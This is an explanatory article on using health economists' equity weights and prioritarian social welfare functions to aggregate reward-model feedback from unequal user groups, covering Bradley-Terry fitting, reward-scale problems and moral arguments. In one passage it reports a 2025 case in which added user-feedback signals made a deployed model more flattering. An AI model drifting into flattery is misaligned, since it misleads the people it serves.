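# Equity weights and prioritarian aggregation for reward models that serve unequal groups

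## Reward models, unequal groups and the idea of an equity weight

An equity weight is a number representing how much a small benefit to one group counts relative to the same benefit to another. Health economists use such weights to compare treatments and programmes whose gains fall unevenly, for example across rich and poor neighbourhoods. A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how much a person or group would favour an output of an AI system. Developers fit it to people's choices between outputs, then train the system to produce outputs that the model scores highly.

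A single AI system may benefit some groups more than others. An assistant might give reliable answers to people who write in standard English and worse answers to people who write in a dialect. Training still requires a single score, so somebody has to decide, openly or by default, how to combine gains to the two groups. Health economists face a similar decision. They use social welfare functions, which are formulas that turn the benefit levels of several groups into one score. They also survey the public about how much total benefit people would give up for a fairer spread.

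### From people's choices to a trained system

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect people's choices between outputs and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the language model in this last step the policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs.

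The second step usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each output a reward r and sets the probability that a person prefers output A to output B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When two outputs have equal rewards, people choose each half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, people choose A 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, they choose A 88% of the time. To fit the model, developers adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the sum of log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over all the comparisons in the data, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out.

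Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists have long used the same formula, which they call the binary logit. Rawat also stresses that people's choices identify only differences between rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a question leaves all the predicted probabilities the same, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own.

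In the third step, developers train the policy to maximize reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. They include the penalty because the reward model is unreliable on outputs unlike those in its training data. The best policy under this objective gives each output its starting probability multiplied by e^(β·r), where r is the output's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A larger β gives the reward more influence relative to the penalty.

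RLHF is now one of a larger set of training methods, and Lambert separately covers reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. For tasks without such a check, people's choices remain one of the two dominant sources of supervision, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). The other is the rubric, a written list of criteria that a grader uses to score an output.

### Pooled feedback is already a rule for combining groups

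Suppose developers collect 1,000 comparisons between the same two answers, A and B. One group of users supplies 800 of them and always picks A, while a second group supplies 200 and always picks B. The Bradley-Terry model fits these data best when A's reward exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 800/200, which is about 1.39. If the policy initially produces both answers equally often, training with β = 1 makes it produce A 80% of the time, and β = 3 makes it produce A more than 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that hard optimisation turns a modest gap in the learned reward into a large shift in behaviour.

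The 1.39 depends on how many comparisons each group supplied, not on how many people are in each group or how much answer A harms the second group. A rater who barely prefers A and a rater who badly needs B each contribute one comparison. If the second group had supplied 800 comparisons and the first 200, the policy would have moved the other way by the same amount.

With more than two outputs, the rule is less obvious. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry fitting combines the views of differing people by Borda count, a voting rule. An output's Borda score here is the probability that it is preferred to a randomly drawn alternative in a randomly drawn comparison. Halpern and colleagues state that in the idealised case of unlimited data and no restriction on each output's reward, the fitted rewards rank outputs exactly as their Borda scores do. The rule favours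 answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people strongly want and others reject. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the resulting danger that averaging can smooth away minorities' rare but important preferences. Some developers go further and replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model, which would discard all 200 choices of B in the example above.

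In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) divide each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons that rater supplied, which they describe as "one person, one voice". If the two groups in the example had equal numbers of raters, this division alone would reduce the reward gap between A and B from 1.39 to zero. They add a second correction because raters are often a convenience sample that over-represents some demographic groups.

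Developers seldom present these steps as decisions about whose benefit counts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues were unusually direct in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, on the judgments of 40 contractors, and wrote that this aligned it to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) compares how developers choose raters and tabulate disagreement. Their practices differ widely, and their technical reports often justify them only in part or not at all.

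Developers set explicit weights on different kinds of feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training a model on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape its behaviour. In April 2025 the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It concluded that this and other changes had weakened its primary signal and helped to make the model more flattering. These weights apply to signals rather than groups of people, but the episode suggests how much changing weights can affect a model's behaviour.

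Weighting every data point equally is also a choice. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that any objective built on an unweighted average implies a view of how benefits should be distributed across people, even if it looks neutral, and that a planner has to choose the weights. Health economists have had to deal with the same default of equal weights.

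### How health economists count benefits

Health economists usually measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent, such as two years at half of full health. The number of QALYs a person can expect over a lifetime is their quality-adjusted life expectancy, or, loosely, their expected healthy years.

A standard cost-effectiveness analysis divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it produces and compares the result with a threshold. Cookson's 2024 lecture *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* gives England's customary threshold as around £30,000 per QALY. The threshold represents the health that the same money would have produced elsewhere in the health service.

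The analysis adds up QALYs without regard to who receives them, so a QALY for someone who can expect 74 healthy years counts the same as one for someone who can expect 62. This is egalitarian in one sense, since nobody's year counts for more because of who they are, but it also means that the result does not depend on how health is distributed. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, call the approach health-maximising and contrast it with survey evidence that most people would give up some total health for a more equal distribution.

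Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis keeps the total and adds a breakdown by social group. Analysts split the population, often into fifths by neighbourhood deprivation, and estimate the healthy years each fifth can expect without the new treatment. They then estimate how much each group gains, which depends on how common the disease is in that group, how many patients take up the treatment and how well it works for them. Finally, they subtract the health each group loses because the money is no longer available for other services. Cookson illustrates the starting inequality with England, where people in the most deprived fifth can expect about 12 fewer QALYs over their lives than people in the least deprived fifth.

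When a treatment raises total health and also narrows the gap between groups, a decision-maker needs no weights to approve it. The choice is harder when the two aims conflict. Cookson describes two simplified, hypothetical examples from England. A medicine for sickle cell disease, which is more common in deprived areas, would reduce health inequality but costs £40,000 per QALY and so misses the cost-effectiveness threshold. Lung checks for smokers and former smokers pass easily at about £14,300 per QALY, but could widen inequality because fewer people in deprived areas took up the trial programme behind the estimates. To decide such cases, an analyst has to say how much total health a narrower gap is worth.

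### The Atkinson function

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a way of doing this for incomes in 1970, and health economists later adopted it. The Atkinson social welfare function has one adjustable number, the inequality aversion ε. For groups with population shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and benefit levels h₁, h₂ and so on, it is

equally distributed equivalent = (p₁·h₁^(1−ε) + p₂·h₂^(1−ε) + …)^(1/(1−ε)).

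The equally distributed equivalent is the level of benefit that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. Calculating it involves raising each group's level to the power 1−ε, averaging the results by population share, and then reversing the power to return to the original units. At ε = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it. The shares p reflect only the size of each group. Cousins (2021) notes in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* that weighting by size ensures that splitting a group into two equally well-off halves leaves the score unchanged.

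The Atkinson index measures inequality as one minus the ratio of the equally distributed equivalent to the mean. This is the fraction of the average that a society could give up in return for perfect equality without being worse off by its own standard.

The equity weight comes from the slope of the function. A small gain to a person at level h raises the score in proportion to h^(−ε), which shrinks as h grows whenever ε is above zero. The gain of a person in the poorer group therefore counts, relative to the same gain in the richer group,

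(h_rich / h_poor)^ε times as much.

Robson and colleagues illustrate this with a population whose poorer half can expect 62 healthy years and whose richer half can expect 74. The median respondent in their Dutch survey had an ε of 5.36, and an earlier English survey produced a median of 10.95. The ratio 74/62 is about 1.19. Raised to the power 5.36 it gives a weight of about 2.6, and raised to the power 10.95 it gives about 6.9. Other values of ε fill in the scale:

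| ε | Position on the scale | Weight on the poorer half's gains | Equally distributed equivalent (years) | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Utilitarian | 1 | 68.0 | 0 |
| 1 | Nash | 1.19 | 67.7 | 0.4% |
| 5.36 | Dutch median | 2.6 | 66.6 | 2.0% |
| 10.95 | English median | 6.9 | 65.4 | 3.8% |
| Infinity | Max-min | Unlimited | 62.0 | 8.8% |

Three rules that philosophers and economists often treat as rivals thus correspond to different values of ε. Utilitarian aggregation (ε = 0) adds or averages benefits and gives no extra weight to the worse off. Nash social welfare (ε = 1) is the geometric mean. Max-min, the limit as ε goes to infinity, counts only the worst-off group. Every positive, finite value of ε gives a form of prioritarian aggregation, in which a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Philosophers dispute the moral reasons for this extra weight.

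With health levels this close together, the Nash row is barely distinguishable from the plain average. The effect of a given ε depends on the ratio between the groups. If one group had ten times the benefit of another, ε = 1 would already give the worse-off group a weight of ten.

Robson and colleagues apply the weights to a choice between two equally costly policies. Policy A gives one extra healthy year to each person in the poorer half, and policy B gives two extra years to each person in the richer half. Policy B has the higher average, 69 years against 68.5. With ε = 5.36, policy A has the higher equally distributed equivalent, 67.34 years against 67.16. The ranking reverses at an ε of about 3.8, so the choice depends on the value of ε, which no medical trial can determine.

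The same holds for Cookson's sickle cell example. With ε = 10, the cost per equity-weighted QALY falls from £40,000 to about £28,100, which is below the threshold, and any ε of 8 or more would bring it below. The cost for the lung checks rises to about £16,300, still well within the threshold. Cookson considers values of ε from 0 to 11 plausible, based on public surveys. He adds that taking inequality into account usually doesn't change the conclusion of a standard analysis, though in some cases it might justify a threshold up to 30% higher.

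Health economists also use the Kolm-Pollak function, which depends on absolute gaps between groups, whereas the Atkinson function depends on ratios. The Kolm-Pollak equity weight is e^(κ·(h_rich − h_poor)), where κ is the function's own inequality aversion parameter. A gap of 12 years therefore gives the same weight whether the levels are 62 and 74 or 22 and 34.

### Direct and indirect weights

The poorer half gets a weight of 2.6 only because it can expect fewer healthy years. Economists call this an indirect equity weight, which follows from a person's level of benefit through a social welfare function and shrinks as that level rises. If the poorer half could expect 70 healthy years and the richer half still expected 74, the weight at ε = 5.36 would fall to about 1.35, and at equality it would be 1.

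A direct equity weight applies to the group itself. A government might decide that a QALY for someone in the poorest fifth counts double, and the rule would still apply if the poorest fifth became as healthy as everyone else. Robson and colleagues combine both kinds of weight in one formula. They multiply the ratio of two fixed weights, which depend on a person's rank in the income distribution, by the Atkinson term (h_rich / h_poor)^ε. A respondent may care about unequal health, about poverty as such, or about both, and the formula lets the researchers distinguish these attitudes in their survey.

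Machine-learning researchers have arrived at the same combination. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a limited budget of human feedback among many people. Its formula contains a fixed weight for members of a chosen group and a second factor that shrinks as the training data represent a person's preferences more accurately.

To use a direct weight, a developer needs to know only which group each rater belongs to. In the earlier example, counting each of the second group's comparisons four times would offset the first group's larger number of comparisons and bring the reward gap to zero. An indirect weight requires a measure of how well each group fares, on a scale with a meaningful zero, because the Atkinson formula takes ratios of levels. Healthy years have such a zero, but Bradley-Terry rewards do not. A direct weight needs less data but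 more justification, because someone has to name the favoured groups in advance and defend the list after circumstances have changed.

Applying either kind of weight to a reward model raises two questions. The first is which outputs the policy would learn to produce, and whether the worse-served groups would be better off, if developers replaced the plain average over pooled feedback with an Atkinson function or gave some groups' choices a fixed extra weight. The second is where the weights would come from. Health economists can base their values of ε on surveys of the public. A developer would need a comparable source, and reasons it could give to the people whose feedback would count for less.

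## How equity weights would change the training target, and why the reward scale matters

A developer who aggregates rewards with an Atkinson function may train a different policy from the one with the highest average reward. The minimum ε needed for this depends on the scale of the rewards, which people's choices between outputs only partly determine. An invented example illustrates this.

### Three policies for two groups

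Suppose a single assistant serves group A, with 80% of users, and group B, with 20%. The developer can train policy P, Q or R. In the table below, each column heading gives a policy's average reward for group A, then for group B. Each row gives the equally distributed equivalent for each policy at one of four values of ε.

| | P (0.90, 0.50) | Q (0.85, 0.65) | R (0.70, 0.70) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
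| ε = 0 (plain average) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.70 | P |
| ε = 1 (Nash) | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.700 | Q |
| ε = 10.95 (English median for health) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Q |
| ε infinite (max-min) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 | R |

Moving from P to Q takes 0.05 from each user in group A and gives 0.15 to each user in group B. Group A is four times as large, so the average falls by 0.01 (a loss of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and a gain of 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03). A little inequality aversion is enough to rank Q above P, which happens at an ε of roughly 0.7. Moving from Q to R takes another 0.15 from each user in group A and gives only 0.05 to each user in group B, so R has the highest score only when ε is above about 22.5.

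A direct equity weight counts group B's rewards w times as much as group A's. Q overtakes P when w passes 1.33, and R overtakes Q when w passes 12. An indirect weight shrinks as the gap between the groups closes. With ε = 10.95, a small gain to group B counts about 620 times as much as the same gain to group A at P, but only about 19 times as much at Q. Q therefore still beats R at this ε, although a fixed weight of 620 would make R the best policy by a wide margin.

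Training usually changes a policy in small steps, so the weights at the current policy determine the direction of each step. Group B has 20% of the total weight under the plain average. If training started from P, group B would initially have 31% with ε = 1 and more than 99% with ε = 10.95. With the higher value, the developer would at first be training the assistant almost entirely for group B, a fifth of its users.

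### Copying a parameter from health

In the earlier health example, where the two halves of the population are 12 healthy years apart, the same ε of 10.95 gives a weight of only about 7. The formula raises the ratio between the groups to almost the eleventh power, and that ratio is about 1.2 in the health example, whereas group A's reward under P is 1.8 times group B's. The English respondents behind that median were judging gaps in health, so their answers are weak evidence about what they would want if one group had 80% more of something than another.

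The ratio of 1.8 is also arbitrary. Adding 1 to every reward changes no Bradley-Terry prediction, but it turns P's rewards into 1.90 and 1.50 and cuts the weight on group B from about 620 to about 13. Adding 10 cuts it to 1.5. The addition can also change which policy is chosen. With ε = 1, Q originally beats P by 0.806 to 0.800. Adding 1 to every reward puts P ahead by 1.812 to 1.808, and Q does not overtake P until ε reaches about 1.6.

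Statisticians normally fix the missing constant by convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes two common conventions, making the scores sum to zero or setting one chosen item's score to zero. The first makes some scores negative unless all of them are equal, and the Atkinson formula has no general meaning for negative levels. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) describes a family of power functions that accepts negative levels, but it works only for ε below 1 and needs a second parameter for how much levels below zero count. The position of zero matters even more with these functions.

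The Kolm-Pollak function avoids this difficulty because it uses gaps, which stay the same when every reward rises by 1. But its parameter κ depends on the unit of measurement. A κ of about 0.16 per healthy year gives the same weight of 7 for the 12-year gap between the halves of the population. In the example, the gap at P is 0.4 reward points, so a κ of 0.16 gives a weight of 1.07, which leaves P as the best policy. A developer could therefore use the same public attitude to a health gap to justify a weight of 620 or 1.07 for the same assistant, depending on the formula.

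### Who is worse off?

So far both groups' rewards have been on one scale, but a developer who fits a separate reward model to each group's choices gets an arbitrary constant in each. Adding 0.5 to group B's model alone gives rewards of (0.90, 1.00) for P, (0.85, 1.15) for Q and (0.70, 1.20) for R. Group A now appears worse off under all three policies, and P has the highest score at every ε from zero to infinity, including max-min. P's average is still 0.01 higher than Q's.

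Collecting more data of the same kind would not help us tell which version is right, because each rater compares one output with another, and nobody compares being a user in group A with being a user in group B. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a similar problem across subjects. If raters compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code, the data provide no basis for comparing rewards across the two. The constant can even differ from one prompt to the next, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, which makes the problem worse when the groups ask different questions.

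*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves how restrictive it is to require that a rule rank outputs the same way whatever constants the groups' reward models contain. If a rule has this property and the set of possible outputs is rich enough, the difference in score between two outputs can depend only on how much each group's reward changes from one to the other. Under weak conditions such as continuity, the rule must then be a weighted sum of the groups' rewards plus a constant. The theorem excludes max-min and Nash, and the same reasoning excludes every other Atkinson function with ε above zero.

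Direct equity weights pass this test because a weighted sum is the form the theorem allows. Shirali and colleagues still recommend equal weights, arguing that unequal ones need a strong justification and are rare in practice. Their theorem concerns what developers can recover from choices alone, so it gives no reason to think that max-min or prioritarian aggregation is morally mistaken. A developer with other evidence about levels of benefit could still use either.

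Even the plain average requires more than pooled comparisons. If one user in a hundred came to care a hundred times as strongly as before and the others became indifferent, the average reward of each output would stay the same, but almost all the recorded choices would become 50/50 guesses. Shirali and colleagues use this construction to prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices. To use any of the rules in the example, the developer has to know something about who made each choice.

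### What each rule needs

To work out what any rule requires, economists ask which changes to the numbers carry no real information, then check whether the rule's ranking stays the same under those changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison that the numbers might support. Level comparisons show whether one person is at least as well off as another, unit comparisons show how large one person's gain is relative to another's loss, and zero comparisons show whether a person is above or below some fixed point.

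| Rule | What the rewards must provide | Changes that leave the ranking the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or average, with or without direct weights | Comparable units | A different constant added for each group; one common multiplier |
| Max-min | Comparable levels | Any increasing transformation applied to both groups alike |
| Kolm-Pollak | Comparable levels and a fixed unit | One common constant added |
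| Atkinson, for most values of ε | Comparable levels and units, and a meaningful zero | One common multiplier |
| Nash (ε = 1) | A meaningful zero for each group | A different multiplier for each group |

The requirements for sums, max-min and prioritarian power functions come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the other two rows follow from the formulas. Nash is unusual because it requires no exchange rate between one group's gains and the other's. Doubling one group's rewards multiplies the product by the same amount under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Nash does still require a zero point for each group.

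Rewards may not be in comparable units across groups. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a reward gap from how consistently people choose. Raters who hurry, or who read the answers in a second language, choose less consistently, so the model infers smaller gaps for the same stakes. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that uniform inattention only rescales the rewards, so it can't be detected from the fit. In the example, if group B's rewards understate its true gains by more than a quarter, Q has the higher average even without an equity weight.

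Correcting a group's units and giving it a direct equity weight both mean multiplying its rewards by a constant. A developer who counts group B's rewards 1.5 times might therefore be favouring group B or only correcting a measurement error, and anyone defending the number in public would need to know which.

A different problem arises when raters choose with perfect consistency, because their choices then don't show how much better one output is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two policies that differ on two prompts, with each policy better on one of them. The recorded choices are the same whichever prompt matters more, so no training method that relies on those choices alone can always find the better policy. The paper proposes collecting cardinal feedback, which measures how much better one output is. The same ambiguity arises when one policy helps group A on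 its questions and the other helps group B.

### Anchoring the scale

A developer could try to supply the missing zero from outside the choice data. The standard way to construct a scale with a true zero is extensive measurement, which Nebel discusses in *Extensive measurement in social choice*. It relies on objects that can be joined so that their measurements add up, like rods laid end to end. Years of life add up in this way. A choice between two answers has nothing comparable to join, so the zero has to come from another method.

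Wang and colleagues subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt, which cancels the arbitrary constant. Their new reward is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the output to the reference. For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used the 85th percentile of their rewards as the reference reward.

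They applied the method to two properties of an output, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the same mathematics works for groups of people. Adding the logarithms of two groups' win probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which is the Nash rule for groups of equal size. One output might beat the reference with probability 0.9 for both groups, and another with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their summed raw rewards are equal. If the two outputs start out equally likely, training on the transformed rewards with a standard penalty makes the balanced output about 1.8 times as likely as the other. Unlike raw reward, win probability has a meaningful zero, at which nobody in the group would ever prefer the output to the reference. It is still a poor measure of how much a preferred output helps.

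For a system serving unequal groups, the natural reference is having no assistant at all. Rewards measured from that reference show each group's gain from the assistant, rather than its level of well-being. If having no assistant has a reward of 0.40 in group A's model and 0.10 in group B's, perhaps because members of group B have nobody else to ask, the gains are (0.50, 0.40) under P, (0.45, 0.55) under Q and (0.30, 0.60) under R. Max-min now favours Q, because group A gains the least under R. The worse a group's alternatives are, the more it seems to benefit and the less priority it receives. That might suit a developer who wants to share the assistant's benefits fairly, but it fits poorly with the prioritarian concern for people who are badly off.

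*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a different baseline. It measures each person's benefit as the improvement over choosing at random between two options, and maximises total benefit while keeping everyone above a floor. It proves that, if preferences are linear, the floor is equivalent to putting extra weight only on the people who would otherwise fall below it. With a floor of zero, checking whether someone has been harmed requires no comparison with anyone else, but maximising the total still requires comparable units.

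Another option is to rescale each group's rewards so that its best available policy scores 1 and its worst scores 0. P then becomes (1, 0), Q becomes (0.75, 0.75) and R becomes (0, 1). These scores depend on which policies are listed. Without R, Q would be (0, 1). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the moral objection that this general approach treats a person content with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar.

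**Task success.** Success rates have an obvious zero and the same unit for everyone, but error rates are an equally obvious measure and can give a different answer. Cousins argues that no way of turning a machine-learning loss into a benefit is clearly neutral, and proposes minimising an average of the groups' losses that gives larger losses extra weight. If the rewards in the example are success rates, group A's rate under P is 1.8 times group B's, but group B's error rate, 50%, is five times group A's. Raised to the power 10.95, the first ratio gives a weight of about 620 and the second gives about 45 million. As a result, Q is the best policy when success rates are used, and R is the best when error rates are used.

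Success rates also treat every failure as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that assigns different costs to different errors, derives those costs by exponentiating Bradley-Terry scores and setting the median cost at 2. The comparisons determine the ratios between costs, while the absolute unit is an explicit modelling choice. A developer could exponentiate groups' rewards in the same way, which would make them all positive and stop a constant added to every original reward from changing an Atkinson ranking of policies. But for ε above 1, an Atkinson function of the exponentiated rewards ranks policies exactly as a Kolm-Pollak function of the original rewards with κ = ε − 1. The ranking would therefore depend on the unit of the original rewards instead of their zero point.

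**Life outcomes.** A third approach sets the weights from a measure of how people's lives are going, such as years of healthy life, and applies them to gains in reward. The developer's ε and the surveys' ε then refer to the same quantity, but the developer must still assume that a reward point is worth the same to both groups. The assistant would probably change lifetime health only slightly, so the weights would hardly change during training. They would work much like direct weights that are revised whenever new health statistics appear.

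Even when benefits are measured in healthy years, equity weights can depend on how those years are defined. In *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy*, Skarda, Lomas and Cookson (2026) compared measures of lifetime health in England using mortality data and a 2018 survey of 7,280 people. They calculated the weight on the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods relative to the least deprived fifth. At ε = 1, all the measures gave similar weights. At ε = 10, the weight was 4.79 using quality-adjusted years based on the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire, and 21.69 using years in self-reported good health.

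The two measures imply different zero points. The questionnaire scores each year on a scale from full health down to a state as bad as death, with a few states scoring lower still. The good-health measure has only two values, so a year in less than good health counts the same as being dead. On the questionnaire measure, people in the most deprived fifth can expect 66.4 years and those in the least deprived fifth 77.6. On the good-health measure, the figures are 51.4 and 70.0.

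In the three-policy example, a weight of 4.79 would favour Q and a weight of 21.69 would favour R, although public attitudes and the assistant's performance are the same in both calculations. For their own case, Skarda and colleagues propose scoring the healthy state at 0.95 and the unhealthy state at 0.60 instead of 1 and 0. With the adjusted levels they report, the good-health measure also gives a weight of about 4.8 at ε = 10. They caution that they have tested this adjustment only on English data from 2018. It also requires the more detailed questionnaire for calibration, and reward models have no equivalent yet.

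A developer could replace rewards with scores from happiness surveys, which might seem a more direct measure of how people are doing. The scores would still have to be comparable between people, but that problem is more tractable for happiness scores than for rewards. *The comparability of subjective scales*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, identifies four assumptions that happiness scores must satisfy before researchers can compare them cardinally between people. It argues that researchers can assess those assumptions even though nobody can observe feelings directly.

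### When groups share one policy

The results in this example depend on the assistant having to follow a single policy with both groups. If it could follow P with group A and R with group B, the rewards would be 0.90 and 0.70. Neither group does better under any shared policy, so this arrangement ranks first at every value of ε. Equity weights don't affect the choice when each group can have its best policy without lowering the other's reward.

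Research on personalisation tries to address this situation. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's reward weights into a part common to the whole population and a part specific to the user. They applied the method to two datasets of diverse preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment. Such a decomposition could help a developer see how much of a disagreement between groups personalisation might resolve.

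Some conflicts would remain. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy is necessary when the system cannot tell which type of user it is serving, and may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A shared refusal threshold is an example of the second case. A stricter threshold may prevent more misuse but block legitimate questions that one group asks more often. Groups can also compete for the resources to build their separate policies. If a developer can afford 10,000 comparisons, each one it collects from group A leaves one fewer for group B, and equity weights could guide how it divides them.

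### How many questions to ask

An assistant that does not know a user's preferences can ask, but asking takes the user's time. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models how the best number of questions changes with ε. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences, such as whether an email should be formal. Users belong to one of two clusters with opposite tastes, and each preference differs from the cluster's norm with probability p. The assistant is given these patterns but not the user's cluster. It asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. The user's benefit starts at n and falls by one for each question and each wrong guess.

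With ε = 0, asking questions is worthwhile only if it raises the average benefit. When 90% of users belong to one cluster and n is small, the best plan is to ask nothing and serve the majority's taste, which leaves the other 10% with poor results. At higher ε, the assistant hedges by mixing choices that suit each cluster, and it may also ask more questions. But Park and colleagues prove that the best number of questions does not keep rising with ε. In some of their cases with p = 0.1, it rises, then falls back to zero.

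The fall depends on how much each question reduces a user's benefit. If the assistant asks about everything, every user's benefit is n − n = 0, which is equal but useless. A user for whom every guess is wrong also ends with zero, however many questions the assistant asks. Extra questions therefore cannot improve the worst possible outcome, so a max-min planner can only minimise the number of users who suffer it.

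Another test of the model used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with each person's top two treated as liked. Each question reduced the benefit by 0.3 instead of 1. The best number of questions was four at ε = 0, nine at ε = 5 and ten at ε = 10. Asking all ten leaves everyone with a benefit of 7, and the worst possible outcome improves by 0.7 with each question, so higher values of ε always favour asking more.

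At very high ε, the best plan is to ask no questions when the penalty for a question equals the penalty for a wrong guess, and to ask every question when the question penalty is 0.3. Even with a precise survey measurement of ε, we could not choose between these plans without a separate estimate of how users value their time. Park and colleagues assume that this value is the same for everyone but acknowledge that it varies with people's circumstances.

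## Moral arguments for and against extra weight for the worse off

Even a developer who could measure benefits perfectly would need a reason to give extra weight to the worse off. People often confuse three such reasons. The same resource may do more good for a poor person, a benefit of the same size may matter more when its recipient is badly off, or inequality may be bad in itself. These reasons support different weights and face different objections.

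### Resources, priority and equality

Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) uses an example from Thomas Nagel to separate the reasons for favoring the worse off. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The disabled child could get special treatment in a city, while the healthy child would flourish in a suburb. Parfit assigns the healthy and disabled children well-being levels of 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30, but Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child. An Atkinson function ranks the city higher once its inequality-aversion parameter ε exceeds about 1.9.

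Diminishing marginal utility, the tendency of a resource to bring smaller benefits to people who already have more, can't explain Nagel's judgement. An extra £100 may heat a poor family's home but make little difference to a rich one. Utilitarians can favour the poor family without giving extra weight to the worse off, because the poor family's benefit is larger. But in Parfit's example, each unit stands for an equal benefit whoever receives it, and the disabled child has less to gain.

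Parfit's alternative is the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." How much a benefit matters depends on the person's absolute level of well-being. Parfit compares this with altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. An egalitarian, in Parfit's sense, instead thinks it is bad in itself that one child is worse off than the other.

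Diminishing marginal utility justifies a weight on resources, or on any measure that understates what poorer people gain. US officials gave this reason in 2023 for weighting money by income. Diminishing marginal utility does not justify any further weight once a developer has measured benefits correctly. An indirect weight on correctly measured benefits can still express priority for the worse off, because it depends on how well off the recipient is. A direct weight on a group stays the same however well off its members are, so it expresses that priority only roughly, and only while the members are worse off. A direct weight could also express a separate claim, such as redress for past mistreatment.

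An indirect weight can also express a concern for equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), by Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug, describes a theorem that any prioritarian ranking can be rewritten as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. In the earlier health example, the Dutch median ε gives a score of 66.6 healthy years. An egalitarian can read this as the average of 68.0 minus a penalty of 1.4 for inequality, and a prioritarian can read it as a sum in which the poorer half's years count for more, but training on the score would produce the same policy either way.

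### The prioritarian formula and its rivals

Adler's work turned the Priority View into a social welfare function that economists can apply. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, describe it as adding up well-being after a concave transformation, meaning one whose slope falls as well-being rises. The score is

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + …,

where w₁ and w₂ are people's levels of well-being and g is the transformation. Taking g(w) = w^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or log w when ε = 1, gives the same ranking as the Atkinson function.

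The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this formula with its rivals using three conditions:

- Pigou-Dalton: moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the gap between them shrinks, is an improvement if nobody else is affected.
- Separability: the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the levels of people who fare the same in both.
- Continuity: if one outcome is better than another, it remains better after a small enough change in everyone's level.

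Among rankings that count an outcome as better whenever somebody gains and nobody loses, and that ignore who is at which level, only the prioritarian ones meet all three conditions. Utilitarians reject Pigou-Dalton because a transfer leaves the total unchanged. Direct weights are outside this comparison because they depend on who is at which level.

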